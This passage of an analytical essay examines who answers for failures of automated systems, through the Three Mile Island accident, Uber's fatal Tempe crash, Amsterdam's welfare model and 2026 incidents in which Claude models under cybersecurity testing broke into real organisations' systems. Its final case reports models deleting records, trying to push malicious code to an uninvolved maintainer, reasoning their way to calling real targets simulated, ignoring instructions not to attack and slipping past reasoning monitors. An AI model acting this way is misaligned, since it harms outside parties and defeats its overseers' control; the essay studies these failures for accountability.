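Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. While clearing a clogged pipe, workers accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for those closed valves, and the operators had to infer one crucial water level from the level in another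 tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves, and designers had built a control room that misled the people in it. Elish studies a few accidents and their press coverage, so she shows that operators can get the blame in this way, but not how often they do.

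Run-time logs can encourage the same mistake. When an operator shuts off a pump, the log records the time to the second and the operator's name. The decision to leave a gauge off the control panel never appears in the log, because somebody made it years before the run. An investigator who starts from the log will therefore consider the operator first and may never consider the designer. To correct for this, the log should include what the operator's screen showed at the time, and the specification should name the people who decided what the screen would show.

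Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would deliberately place responsibility on the user. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely in society, so a user who sends it out lends it her own right to act and must answer for what it does. This closes the gap, but it puts the burden on somebody who may know very little about how the machine works. They expect this burden to push companies indirectly towards making safer machines. That would require users to know which machines are dangerous and be free to refuse them, but a loan officer, for example, does not choose the model her bank uses.

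### A specification that suits its author

If meeting the specification shifts responsibility to the operator, manufacturers have a reason to promise very little. A car company might specify only that its car steers itself while an alert driver is ready to take over at any moment. The car then works as specified even when it steers towards a barrier, and every crash counts as the driver's failure to intervene. A bank could promise that its model gives identical applications identical scores, which almost any program does.

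The maker of a learning-based system can escape responsibility with a written warning more easily than a candle maker could by printing "may explode" on the box. As Matthias notes, people share an understanding of how candles behave without needing a manual. They share few such expectations about learning-based systems yet, so the maker's text has more influence than it should.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would limit this freedom by requiring makers to reduce the risk of failure as far as is technologically feasible. If a maker does this and also keeps the risk to each affected person as small as possible, Simpson and Müller would accept that nobody is culpable for the remaining accidents, as when a well-built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this lets engineers set the standard by which others judge them. They point to medical negligence law,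 where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about what was reasonable, partly because those opinions may serve the profession's interests.

A forum could treat specifications in the same way, asking both whether the maker met its specification and whether an informed outsider would have found that specification acceptable. Dated versions would help. If a bank's test found a difference of eleven points between two groups, and a week later the bank raised its limit from five points to twelve, the regulator could see that the change came after the test and ask why.

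### When every part complies

A bank can also break a requirement even when each of its departments has kept it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) of Santander's AI laboratory, gives an example about applicants with short credit histories. These applicants are as creditworthy as the others, but a lender's estimates of them are less certain, and each component of the lending system subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

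Suppose the margin subtracted from each estimate is 10 points for a long history and 40 for a short one, and the cut-off is 620. In both groups, the estimates before subtraction are spread evenly from 600 to 700. An applicant with a long history needs an estimate of 630, so the bank approves 70% of that group. An applicant with a short history needs 660, so it approves 40%. The local check requires only that people with the same adjusted score get the same decision, and every component always passes it.

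This would happen with a single component too, so the example shows a badly chosen check more than the effect of combining parts. The researchers describe it as a problem of shared signals and measurement quality. To isolate the effect of combining parts, suppose separate teams run checks for fraud, income and credit, and each may let the pass rates of two groups differ by up to five percentage points. Each check passes 90% of the group A applicants who reach it and 86% of those in group B. Every team is within its limit, but 72.9% of group A and 63.6% of group B pass all three checks, a difference of 9.3 points.

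Each team can show the regulator a log with no violations. By Kiener's test all three teams are answerable, but the regulator should start with whoever set limits for the parts but not for the whole system. The bank needs a requirement for the final decision and a named person who answers for it.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring the agents' joint behaviour and withdrawing their authority when it goes wrong. So far they have illustrated this only in simulations. They also cite a proof that it is computationally very hard, in the worst case, to determine whether a collective decision procedure has any outcomes for which no individual is responsible. They conclude that organisations cannot rely on exhaustive checks before launch. That is a fair conclusion for a large population of agents, but a bank with three checks in a row can work through the combinations by hand.

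### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, turn something close to Matthias's argument into a theorem. It applies when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. If the agents are autonomous enough, the theorem states, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

- **Attributability.** Only those who had a causal effect on the outcome bear responsibility for it.
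- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability that she could have given the outcome, knowing what she knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They assume that each agent mixes a policy its supervisor wants with one of its own, that members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they have a causal effect on it, and that the loop settles into a stable state. From these assumptions they derive that no member can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy of the loop's least autonomous agent.

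If a loop consists of one loan officer and two agents, and all three members have an autonomy of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), each member's share of responsibility can be at most 0.28. The shares then add up to at most 0.84, so at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In general, a loop with n members has this gap when each member's autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.67 for three members.

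The arithmetic is correct, but the conditions conflict even where there is no AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing somebody on the way home, and he kills a woman. Foreseeability caps his share at 1%, and the victim's share, if she has one, would be just as small, so the shares can't add up to the 100% that completeness requires. The same conflict arises whenever the people who caused an accident all thought it very unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities for the outcome add up to at least 1, which is false for the driver and his victim.

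The limit on foresight does not hold for common outcomes. If the loop approves 90% of loans, the officer can predict an approval with about 90% confidence, however little she understands the agents. A formula in the appendix includes a term for how often the outcome occurs anyway, but the lemma that supports the theorem omits that term.

Completeness assumes that responsibility is a fixed total divided into shares. Kiener rejects that view, and the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern define can add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of Completeness, but under that doctrine a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole harm, which does not fit shares that add up to 1. If responsibility has no fixed total, the missing 16% does not represent unassigned responsibility.

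The theorem also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop causally affects. That leaves out the executive who installed the loop and the vendor that trained the agents, whom a regulator would probably question first. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the result no longer holds if accountability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Courts and regulators already hold companies to account in roughly that way.

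There is also no evidence that real systems cross the threshold. In the paper's three worked examples, a hospital and a trading firm fall below it and a government office has no loop. The trading firm crosses it only after the researchers raise its agents' autonomy. The researchers acknowledge that their tests on 3,000 simulated systems check the model's internal consistency. They advise against letting an agent observe and adapt to its reviewer's reactions within the same decision cycle. This advice is sensible even without the theorem, because a reviewer will find it harder to foresee the behaviour of an agent that is adjusting to her.

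### Agents that give accounts

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose that software agents themselves give accounts of their actions and demand them from others. An agent that expected questions would decide beforehand which information to keep. After a failure, it would explain what it had done and point out any circumstances beyond its control. The questioner, which might be another agent, could then ask for a correction or supply a better plan. For example, a bank's lending agent might ask a valuation agent why it had lowered its valuation of a house by $20,000, learn that it had used the wrong sale record, and have the figure corrected before anyone refused the loan.

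They expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it might face sanctions. They also acknowledge research showing that people take fewer risks when they expect to answer for their actions, but think that rational agents should avoid this unless their designers build in human biases. That is doubtful, because if a lending agent faces a sanction for every default but none for refusing a good payer, it is rational for the agent to refuse too many people, even without human biases.

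Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke give the main argument against treating machines as responsible parties. To be held responsible, someone must be able to recognise other people's rights and be subject to blame or punishment, and they see no sign that machines can meet this standard. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add a practical worry about "electronic personhood", a legal status for machines that a European Parliament resolution proposed in 2017. This status might help victims get compensation, but it could also draw attention away from the people who should have prevented the harm.

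Another problem is that an agent's account of its conduct is itself an output of the system under investigation. A language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did, so an auditor has to check the account against the trace. Cranefield and Oren's proposal is more promising as a way to collect evidence than as a way to assign responsibility. An agent can question another within seconds of a strange result and log the reply, whereas a human inquiry may begin months later. If the valuation agent's explanation is false, an officer of the bank should still have to explain why the bank relied on it.

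## Three cases followed from specification to responsibility

The same four questions apply to a fatal crash in Arizona, a welfare experiment in Amsterdam and a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026. What had someone specified, what did anyone observe, how did the two differ, and who answered for the difference?

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and died at the scene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

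Uber had restricted the car to mapped routes and a top speed of 45 mph. One operator sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls and take over in an emergency. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned to that class and the object's movements so far. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane.

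The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's speed to predict that she would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It assumed that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the record of its movements and started again.

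Uber also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software held off braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking during tests.

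The car's data show what the software made of Herzberg as she walked across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
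| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane, so the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane, so the alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |

A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

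A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 mph, but Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have made that reduction much smaller.

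Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) summed up the fault as an inability to anticipate jaywalkers. The software did fail to anticipate one, but it never applied its special treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks, because it never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. The rule about discarding her movements probably contributed more to the failure, because the software kept treating her as newly detected even though she had been crossing for more than five seconds.

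Because the car reported no sensor or system failures and its braking followed the design, most of the divergence came from a wrong specification. Comparing the trace with Uber's emergency braking rules would have revealed no violation. The operator, however, plainly departed from her instructions. Uber could have noticed such lapses in its video of operators, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had also recently gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

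The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. However, the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

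In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

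Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this outcome. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez only had to look up, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber chose to rely on one person's attention and then seldom checked whether she was attentive, and no criminal court made anyone at the company justify that choice.

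Uber had to explain itself to the NTSB, and it changed both its software and its operations after the crash. The software now kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and it could brake to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, brought back the second operator, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Several of these changes needed no new technology, so it is harder to excuse Uber for not making them before the crash.

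### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a fair model that was open to inspection, to avoid repeating a scandal from elsewhere in the Netherlands. *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, published by the Dutch newspaper Trouw, recounts how earlier attempts to catch benefit fraud with biased algorithms had harmed innocent people. Trouw investigated Amsterdam's model with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *MIT Technology Review*, which published Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

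The model, Smart Check, gave each welfare application a risk score. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was meant to replicate the first screening by city staff, who look for mistakes and pass worrying applications to an investigator. A high score led to an investigation rather than an immediate refusal, but this still meant that an official would examine an honest applicant's finances and home life.

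The city wrote down much of what it wanted before the pilot. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality or gender. The city chose a type of model whose scores staff could break down by characteristic. It also defined fairness as spreading the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. Choosing a definition in advance mattered because the several definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three assessments of the project, covering data protection, human rights and ethics.

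The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In testing, the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers reduced this imbalance by changing the weight given to different past cases in training. When the city piloted the model on new applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

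This can happen when the people whom staff chose to investigate in the past are not a representative sample of everyone who applies. Suppose a model flags anyone with a gap in their address history. Among the people in the old investigations, 20% of honest men and 20% of honest women had such a gap, so the model looks fair. Among all new applicants, 10% of honest men and 15% of honest women have one. Honest women are now 50% more likely than honest men to face an investigation, although nobody has changed the model.

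This was the kind of divergence in which training fails to meet the specification, and only the pilot revealed it. The city did not try another correction. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project. An elected politician was therefore answerable to the city council for a definite promise about fairness that the model had not met. The register gives September 2023 as the project's end date but leaves the start date blank.

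Some people had objected to the project regardless of the pilot's results. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. Guo and Geiger report that Paul de Koning, who worked on Smart Check for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

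Correcting the model could not have resolved this objection. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants in every group, it would have satisfied the city's definition, but a computer would still have treated every applicant as a possible suspect. Equal error rates would not satisfy someone who thinks the city should use its money to help people apply correctly. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* suggests that such distrust is hard to reduce, because even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

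The city can reply that staff were already screening applications, and that their judgement may have been biased in ways nobody had measured. This is a good argument for testing the staff too, but it does not show that recipients should accept a new system of suspicion. The city carefully specified how the model should treat groups relative to one another, but the people with the most to lose never agreed to the model's purpose. Under dams and flows, their strong objection could have ruled out the system before anyone trained a model.

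### Claude models in the 2026 cybersecurity tests

Developers and governments test how well AI models can attack computer systems by giving them "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target inside an invented scenario. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models doing such exercises had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident from its own testing. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own, from January, and published a much longer assessment.

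The models received few instructions for such risky tests. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had given it access, and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told the models to stay off it. In all these tests, the testers ran the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that they could measure what the models could do.

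The transcripts leave little doubt about what the models did. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests. In the worst, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

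Noticing these actions took longer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a routine evaluation. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed the incident from January, which turned up in August, so the company had a complete record of it for about seven months before anyone there knew about it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

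Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

Investigators had more trouble explaining why the models acted as they did. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since Claude had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. On that reading, the testers had misinformed the model and it had acted on what they told it. In September the company withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

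Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and considers both more severe forms of behaviour it had already seen.

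AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added to the summary from which the model resumed its work up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

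The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because he had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one they found in the answers favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, though they did not have the training data to check.

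The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. A list of permitted targets would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it would have been a weaker safeguard for Mythos 5, which sometimes attacked despite a direct instruction not to.

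It is unclear whether later models behave better. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates were 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for each of the other four models.

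Anthropic suggests that changes to its training explain the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects such a test may behave differently when it does not. In September, at least, the two organisations differed mostly in emphasis, because Anthropic called its explanation a hypothesis and was cautious about drawing conclusions from simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the difference as a disagreement.

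People still disagree about how much the test set-up excuses the model. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices "to some degree" enabled the incident. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no safeguards attacked real targets. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but holds that Claude should behave properly even when other protections fail.

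These positions are compatible. Nobody outside would have been affected if either the testers had cut the connection or the model had stopped. Each failure therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and pointing to one does not reduce the other. Willison explains why the attacks were possible but not why a model would continue after reading that its target was an uninvolved person, which would be inexcusable in a human security tester.

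Responsibility for an incident depends on who controlled each part of it. In AISI's incident, AISI was responsible for the set-up and Anthropic for the model. Anthropic emphasises in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that AISI had provided internet access deliberately. Anthropic cannot divide responsibility this way in its own incidents, because although an outside partner had built the exercises, Anthropic ran them, trained the models and kept the transcripts without reading them.

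Both organisations have publicly explained what happened and changed their practices. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume after AISI had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. Anthropic tightened its requirements for partners and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its staff and transcripts for an independent investigation. METR can question Anthropic and judge its answers, but it cannot fine Anthropic or compensate the organisations whose systems Claude entered. Anthropic has notified those organisations, and they may still go to court.

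### Which step made the difference

The written specification was decisive in Amsterdam. The city had defined unfairness before the pilot, so when the bias changed direction, Smart Check failed the test and officials could not easily switch to a definition under which it passed. Amsterdam was also the only case in which observation led somebody to stop the system before it went into regular use. Tracing hardly mattered, because the city could abandon the model without knowing exactly why the bias had reversed.

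Uber's car recorded enough data for investigators to follow the software's mistakes to a tenth of a second. Its specification was poor, however, because nobody had required the car to keep track of a moving object whose class was uncertain. Observation failed too, because supervisors seldom watched the video of distracted operators that was available before the crash. Through tracing, investigators identified the company's failures quite precisely, but the operator was the only person convicted.

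The boundary in the cybersecurity tests was not stated, and in Anthropic's case nobody was watching as the models crossed it. Tracing was most useful there. Investigators could restart Mythos 5 in the middle of its task, change one fact and see what it did, which no one could do with the operator in Tempe. Anthropic had at first put most of the blame on the set-up, but the reruns overturned that explanation. They have not shown what in the training produced the behaviour, so nobody can yet say which decision at Anthropic someone should have to justify.
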